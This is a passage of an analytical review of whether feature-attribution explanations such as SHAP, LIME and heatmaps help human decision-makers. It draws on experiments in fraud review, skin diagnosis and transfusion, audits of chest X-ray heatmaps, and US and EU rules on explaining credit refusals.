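In their audit of value functions, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared standard scores for attributions with the attributions' effects on people. The cases came from five datasets, including loan applications and real card payments. Only five of the 37 reviewers were professional fraud analysts, but 25 already knew about Shapley values.

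For each case, a reviewer saw the model's score and the case details. Most cases also had an explanation, which was a chart of the four largest attributions with a short sentence for each bar, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The reviewer marked the case as a risk or not, then reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Only the value function used to compute the attributions varied between types of explanation.

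The last three columns below are odds ratios, adjusted for case difficulty and reviewer experience. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| How missing features are filled in | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
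| Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn independently | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Altered cases that get another decision | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Real cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

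Reviewers found the version with the best deletion score the most confusing and the version with the best insertion score the second most confusing. They found the charts clearest when the method drew each missing feature independently, even though this produces many impossible inputs. In a case-by-case analysis, none of the standard scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Sparser attributions were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that sparsity makes an explanation easier to read. This is weak evidence against short explanations, because the chart had four bars regardless of how sparse the attribution was.

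The audit could not test whether the scores predict better decisions, because no version reliably changed accuracy. It also can't exclude a moderate benefit. For the version with an accuracy ratio of 1.19, the standard error is consistent with a true ratio of up to about 1.7, which would raise a reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 87%.

Confidence clearly rose with three of the eight versions. With the conditional version's odds ratio of 1.58, a reviewer who would otherwise report strong confidence 50% of the time would report it 61% of the time. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Their concern is reasonable, but they measured confidence and overall accuracy, not whether explanations led reviewers to accept more wrong predictions. Reviewers were much less accurate when the model's score was wrong,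 with or without an explanation. They may have followed the model, or those cases may have been hard for people as well as the model.

### Skin diagnosis when the AI is right and when it is wrong

A larger experiment did measure how people responded to wrong predictions. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025 preprint; revised version published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from a model that was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. The other groups also saw a GradCAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

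| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| GradCAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they had AI help. There were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they agreed with a correct prediction or disagreed with a wrong one. The changes in accuracy therefore also show how much each explanation increased agreement with the AI. Compared with the prediction alone, adding the heatmap made almost no difference. Adding the written explanation increased agreement by 4.8 points when the AI was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong, so it made people more willing to accept the advice without making them better at judging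 it.

It still gave the best overall result, because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same, written explanations would beat plain predictions whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Yet participants averaged 75.8% accuracy with AI help, while the AI's accuracy was 83.3%, so they would have done better to accept every prediction.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which they typed up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Predictions without explanations helped them most. Unlike the lay participants, experienced physicians did not lose accuracy when the AI gave a wrong answer with a written explanation.

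Expertise is a plausible reason for the difference. Zewe's MIT article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians were more likely to recognise the AI's errors. But the two groups did different tasks, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians' accuracy also could not fall much, because they were right only 11.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for lay participants. Both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion.

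Heatmaps also added little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

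### Adding context to a SHAP chart

A SHAP chart shows a clinician measurements and bars, but not what they mean for the patient. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (Hur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a written clinical explanation fills this gap. In the experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about ordering blood for operations, saw a model's recommendation and could then change their decisions. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation.

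They measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is

(final decision − first decision) / (recommendation − first decision)

A surgeon who plans to order 2 units, sees a recommendation of 6 and orders 5 has a weight of advice of 0.75. The average was 0.50 for the recommendation alone, 0.61 with the SHAP plot and 0.73 with the added explanation. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings rose in the same order. The added context increased acceptance and trust, but the experiment's results can't be used to judge whether the final orders were better for patients, because a high weight of advice is harmful when the recommendations are wrong.

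The effect may come partly from adding any text at all. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared a SHAP chart alone, the chart with generic text, and the chart with text that a language model wrote for the user's situation. Lay participants' average understandability ratings were 1.55, 2.64 and 3.28 respectively, so the generic text accounts for nearly two-thirds of the rise. Medical experts could already interpret the chart and preferred short explanations. The sample was very small, so the proportions are only suggestive.

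*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested the effects of attribution method and format separately. In experiments with members of the public and medical students, it compared SHAP charts with occlusion explanations shown as either charts or text. Both groups reported understanding and trusting the occlusion explanations more, but only when these were shown as text. The format therefore seems to have mattered more than the attribution method.

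*Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) turned explanations into short narratives. For questions about why the model had not made a different decision, 80.3% of respondents found the narratives coherent, compared with 66.0% for SHAP plots. For questions about what would happen if something changed, the figures were 81.7% for narratives and 73.8% for SHAP plots. About 85% called the narratives useful, but Hase and Bansal's results are a reason not to treat such opinions as evidence of understanding.

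A test of understanding would check whether a narrative helps readers do something they couldn't do with the numbers alone. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) has a suitable design. In its experiment, language models estimate the size of a prediction's error from the prediction, SHAP values and statistics on the predictive model's accuracy, with or without a narrative based on the same information. The paper describes the narratives as trust heuristics rather than decision aids, but the experiment needs repeating with people.

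Studies in hospitals often measure only approval or use. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules, and nurses who viewed them more tended to be more satisfied (correlation 0.46). The researchers acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and that they did not check whether anyone read the charts correctly. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* surveyed clinicians about a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS and concluded that the clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation.

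### What differed when explanations helped

Some studies report that explanations improved decisions, but several of them showed participants only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice to keep a pilot study short, and acknowledges that people may respond differently to an algorithm that makes errors. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) also gave physicians only correct advice, and found that explanations helped those who were not specialists in the task.

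When all of an AI's advice is correct, anything that makes the advice more convincing improves users' accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the AI is right in a share q of the cases where it disagrees with the user. Each time the user switches to the AI's answer, they gain a correct answer with probability q and lose one with probability 1 − q, for an average gain of 2q − 1. If all the advice is correct, q is 1 and every switch helps, whether the user was persuaded by a sound explanation or a confident tone. If q is 0.4, the user loses an average of 0.2 correct answers per switch, so the same persuasion lowers accuracy.

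An explanation that informs people should make them accept more correct advice and less wrong advice. The written explanations in the skin experiment did not do this for lay users. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations were associated with slightly higher accuracy, by 1.5 points for the standard model and 2.3 points for the biased one, but the second difference was not statistically significant.

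Presentation can also make a difference for people with the expertise to use it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues gave doctors explanations that resembled a dermatologist's reasoning, and report an improvement. A doctor can check a statement that a mole has an irregular border by looking at the border, but a coloured patch or a SHAP value is harder to check. Lay users who saw similar statements in Xu and colleagues' experiment lacked the training to check them.

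The type of explanation also matters. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 118 people, which it rates as the most rigorous of those it covers. In that study, counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another heatmap method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. A counterfactual image shows what would have changed the prediction, so viewers don't have to infer it from highlighted regions. The participants were not medical experts, so clinicians might respond differently.

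Attributions have helped people most when they contained the information the task required. With the income data, people had to predict the model's output, and the same few features recurred in every case. In the wolf and husky photographs, one strong, easily recognised feature determined the output. By contrast, deciding whether a patient has pneumonia requires information about the patient that no description of the model contains.

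### Why faithful attributions fail and unfaithful ones persuade

LIME's weights can be accurate for the changes it samples around an input and still not help people predict the effect of other changes. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, a network classified a film review as positive. The review called the film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". When Hase and Bansal replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", the network classified the review as negative. LIME's explanation of the original review included all three words, but it gave each of its five words a weight below 0.04, while the constant term was 0.91. Someone who read those weights would reasonably expect the prediction to stay the same. People who had seen explanations from the various methods predicted the new classification correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

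Even when an attribution identifies the right feature, the reader has to know why that feature matters. In Jabbour and colleagues' X-rays, the attributions highlighted bones. Readers could recognise this as evidence of bias only if they realised that bone density reflects age and that the model should not have used it to diagnose the lungs.

People judge whether an explanation is persuasive by comparing it with what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians praised SHAP charts partly because the top features were the ones they expected. One said that the chart "matches what I would have guessed at first glance", and another admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. Clinicians would find such a plausible chart just as satisfying if the model had used other features.

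The written explanations in the skin experiment show how an unfaithful explanation can gain that kind of approval. GPT-4V started from the classifier's label and described image features that fitted it, so the text could be convincing without reflecting how the classifier had reached its decision. For one harmless mole that the classifier had labelled a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves did not match, a standard warning sign. The mole did look irregular, so the explanation seemed correct. When the classifier was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, lay participants with written explanations still did 12 percentage points better than those with heatmaps. The poor explanations gave them little reason to agree, so they were responding to the fluent text.

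## How attributions are used in practice and in law

Outside experiments, people choose which explanation method to use and whether to check it. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used such methods. Of these, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. The most common goals were to understand patterns in the data and to increase trust (58.8% each), followed by debugging (52.9%). Only three people were trying to comply with a regulation.

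The respondents, who could give several answers, checked their explanations in these ways:

| Check | Share |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| None, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% |
| None, and unsure whether the explanations were correct | 8.8% |

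The last two rows together make up the 23.5% who assumed their explanations were faithful or did not test them. The most common check, comparing an explanation with what experts believe, is not much better because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Even so, 44.1% said the explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said moderately. The share who did not know how to check the quality of an explanation was also 44.1%. These answers are compatible because a developer can spot a possible data leak in a chart and then confirm it by other means. But people can also feel helped by a chart they have misread, as many of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did.

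The survey sample is too small and too academic to represent industry. Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked in universities and only six in companies. Even if the sample were random, the 44.1% share reporting significant help would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

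Their review of 617 papers has a different weakness, which is that it relied on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. By this count, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. The questions did not cover the quality of the tests. The researchers made 25 spot checks, about one per question, and found an error rate of 12%. That is too few checks to establish the accuracy of any single figure, and errors at that rate could greatly change a figure of 11%. The share of papers with user studies was similar at all six conferences, so chance is unlikely to explain the low figure, but a consistent mistake by the language model would produce the same pattern.

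Only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution, so the review describes explainability research in general. But 70.6% of respondents used attributions, which suggests that these methods remain common in practice after much of the research has moved to other topics.

### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to know why a lender refused them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. A lender cannot simply cite its internal policy or say the applicant's score was too low.

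Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The lender may not omit a principal reason, although the commentary states that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

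The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit are close to what a feature ranking contains. To produce them, the lender can calculate attributions for the refused application, keep the ones that lowered the score, and combine those for columns that measure the same thing. It then translates the largest few into phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

The commentary even describes how to choose a baseline. For a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, it accepts two comparisons. The lender may find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and the points are as follows:

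| Factor | Refused applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Debt | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Age of accounts | 22 | 25 | 27 |
| Total | 72 | 100 | 120 |

The applicant scored 15 points lower on debt and 10 lower on income than the average person near the pass mark, so debt is the first reason. Compared with the average for all applicants, the shortfall is 25 points on income and 18 on debt, so income comes first. Either order is acceptable under the commentary. These differences are the marginal Shapley values for the two baselines, because a scorecard has no interactions between features.

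A neural network or a set of boosted trees does not assign separate points to each factor. The commentary also accepts methods that give substantially similar results, but when features interact, there is no scorecard result to compare them with. The lender has to choose among several value functions, which can rank different reasons first. Retraining can also change the order of correlated features, so two equally accurate versions of a model could give the same applicant different reasons.

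In 2022, the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University published tests of commercial and open-source tools for explaining credit models. They found that some tools could reliably identify features related to a model's refusals, but no tool was best for every purpose. A lender therefore has to test a tool on its own model instead of relying on the tool's reputation.

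In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, wrote that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The Bureau added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. In a 2023 circular, it wrote that a lender may not pick the nearest phrase from the sample form if that phrase does not reflect the actual reason.

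The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should first check its status. The Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. Without the circulars, lenders would still have that duty but would have less official guidance on how to show that a SHAP ranking is accurate.

### Correlated features in credit data

Many features in credit data are correlated, such as the size of a loan and the monthly repayment. *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, reports a simulation of how this affects feature rankings. Both work in the Bank's model review division, but the blog expresses the views of its writers. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent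 in one version and correlated in the other.

In one study, researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network, then ranked the features using SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. They compared each ranking with the order of the true weights over 500 runs. With independent features, the rankings matched the true order almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the correlation was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the list or out of the top ten.

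Cickovic and Serafino emphasise that the correlations were mild, with a median absolute value of about 0.2. But some pairs of features were more strongly correlated, as in real credit data, and those pairs may account for much of the disagreement.

The result is also weaker evidence about faithfulness than the post suggests, because the correct ranking came from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained models. If a random forest relies on a correlated substitute for an important feature, a faithful attribution should rank the substitute highly, but this test would count that as an error. For a linear regression, the exact marginal SHAP ranking depends only on the model's coefficients and the spread of each feature, so correlation can change the ranking only by changing the fitted coefficients.

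The simulation is therefore good evidence against using one SHAP chart to learn what causes people to default. This matters because understanding patterns in data was one of the two most common goals in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey. The simulation is less relevant to refusal notices, which must describe what the lender's own model did.

Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP largely impractical for routine use. They suggest grouping related features under headings such as "credit behaviour" or "socioeconomic status" and reporting one attribution per group. This should give a bank's internal reviewers more stable rankings. But "socioeconomic status" would hardly be a specific reason in a refusal notice, so the lender would still have to say which feature in the group mattered.

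They also recommend altering the inputs in a structured way and examining how the output changes. A lender can do this easily because it has the model. For the applicant above, it could rerun the scorecard with less debt and report whether the decision changed, without dividing responsibility for the decision between income and debt.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Medical imaging tools often show a heatmap so that a doctor can check the model's diagnosis against the image. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that some clinical practices were already using heatmaps for quality assurance in 2022. An audit that year, led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten common findings in chest X-rays. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that all seven consistently did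 worse than the radiologists.

Newer audits have found a similar gap. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used 520 findings that radiologists had outlined on X-rays, and measured how often the highest point of a GradCAM heatmap fell inside the outline. The point fell inside for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, their point fell inside 88.8% of the time.

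Heatmaps seem to work better for large findings. DenseNet-121's heatmaps succeeded 96.4% of the time for enlarged hearts in images from the National Institutes of Health, but the heart is a large target in a predictable place. *XBench* (2025), a benchmark of models that process both images and text, also found reasonable agreement for large findings and poor agreement for small or diffuse ones.

A heatmap can miss the outlined area either because it misrepresents a model that did use the disease, or because it correctly shows that the model used something else. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), which describes a system for ranking X-rays by urgency, experts graded 116 heatmaps. They judged 54.3% clinically acceptable but gave 26.7% the lowest grade, mostly because the heatmaps highlighted pacemaker leads or other hardware instead of the disease.

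If the system did use the pacemaker to judge urgency, those heatmaps were faithful and revealed its reliance on a spurious feature. A test that scored heatmaps by their agreement with experts would give low scores to the most useful ones in the set. Replacing them with heatmaps centred on the lungs would raise the score but hide the system's reliance on the pacemaker.

A heatmap can also agree with radiologists without containing information about the model or even the patient. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four models that answer questions about images: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that they compared the models' heatmaps with anatomical templates,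 which show where a disease appears on average. On typical cases, the heatmaps matched radiologists' markings no better than the templates did. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the disease from the image itself only when it was in an unusual place.

The template is a useful control because it uses no model and is the same for every patient with a given disease, so any agreement it achieves comes from anatomy alone. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* also reports that the models located disease less well when the researchers removed diagnostic information. This fits the researchers' suggestion that a model may produce a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap.

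The IIIT Hyderabad team also asked two radiologists to judge the heatmaps for 124 cases. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped more with the regions radiologists had marked, but the two radiologists rated MedGemma's higher. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap may be more useful to a doctor who wants to see the tissue around the disease. Two radiologists are too few to settle which heatmaps doctors prefer, and neither overlap nor preference shows which model's heatmaps are more faithful.

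Testing faithfulness requires changing the image and running the model again. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested both agreement and faithfulness. They measured agreement by comparing heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 637 X-rays and with detailed outlines on 643. They tested faithfulness by hiding one small square of the image at a time and recording which squares changed the model's answer.

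No method placed more than 22% of its total weight inside the radiologists' outlines. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a random heatmap would place 10% of its weight inside an outline that covers 10% of the image. More informatively, the models' attention overlapped with the correct region no more than with control regions that the researchers had shifted or chosen at random.

The occlusion test revealed a more basic problem with one model, LLaVA-RAD. Hiding parts of the image had almost no effect on its answers, and 99.1% of them stayed the same when it received only the text of the question. Its attention did correlate with the small effects of occlusion, which would usually count in its favour, but no heatmap of the X-ray could explain those answers, however well it matched a radiologist's markings. Occlusion has the usual drawbacks of removal tests, but it measures the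 model's response, which overlap can't do because it only compares the heatmap with what a doctor would expect.

Even a faithful, well-placed heatmap may be of little use. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a map that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist has already found. The map does not identify risk factors or help the radiologist decide what to do next. This may help explain why heatmaps added so little in the experiments with clinicians.

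### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made about them without real human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

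In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result.

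Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give the customer a counterfactual explanation, which tells her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing rights.

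Article 86 of the AI Act, a separate European law, also lets a person ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right can apply even if a human made the final decision, but only where other European law does not already provide it.

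The article covers most of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Most AI systems that read X-rays fall outside the article because they are classed as high-risk as medical devices, not through Annex III. Emergency triage systems are an exception, since Annex III lists them. A patient whose doctor used an ordinary X-ray classifier would therefore usually have to rely on medical law or the GDPR for an explanation, and the GDPR right rarely applies when a doctor makes the diagnosis.

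It is not entirely clear when people can use Article 86. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force shortly before that and postponed the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A refused applicant may therefore have difficulty enforcing the right before December 2027.

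### Whether a feature ranking is enough

For the refused loan applicant discussed earlier, SHAP attributed −60 points to income and −30 to debt. In the United States, a notice giving income and debt as the principal reasons would probably be specific enough, and accurate too, since the decision depended on both. The lender would not have to tell the applicant that repaying $2,000 of debt would have been enough to get the loan.

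The same notice looks inadequate under C-203/22 because it lists the data that mattered but does not explain the procedure or how a change in the data would have affected the result. A statement that the bank would have approved the loan with $2,000 less debt or $5,000 more income would be much closer to what the Court suggested. The bank would have to rerun its model with different inputs to find those amounts, because the attributions do not contain them.

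The words "actually applied" also exclude an explanation that is merely plausible. A company that relies on a SHAP ranking needs evidence that the ranking reflects how the model uses the data, and expert opinion that the ranking is sensible does not provide it. A counterfactual statement is easier to check, since anyone with access to the model can enter the changed data and see whether the decision changes. However, the statement can omit other causes of the refusal, so it may not fully describe the principles applied.

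A ranking could be a useful part of an answer under Article 86, because the features with the largest attributions may well be among the main elements of the decision, but it cannot be the whole answer. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 510, reads the applicant's employment contract and refuses the loan because the contract ends in three months. The attributions divide the score among the features, but the applicant also needs to know that the officer considered the contract, and whether a higher score would have made any difference.
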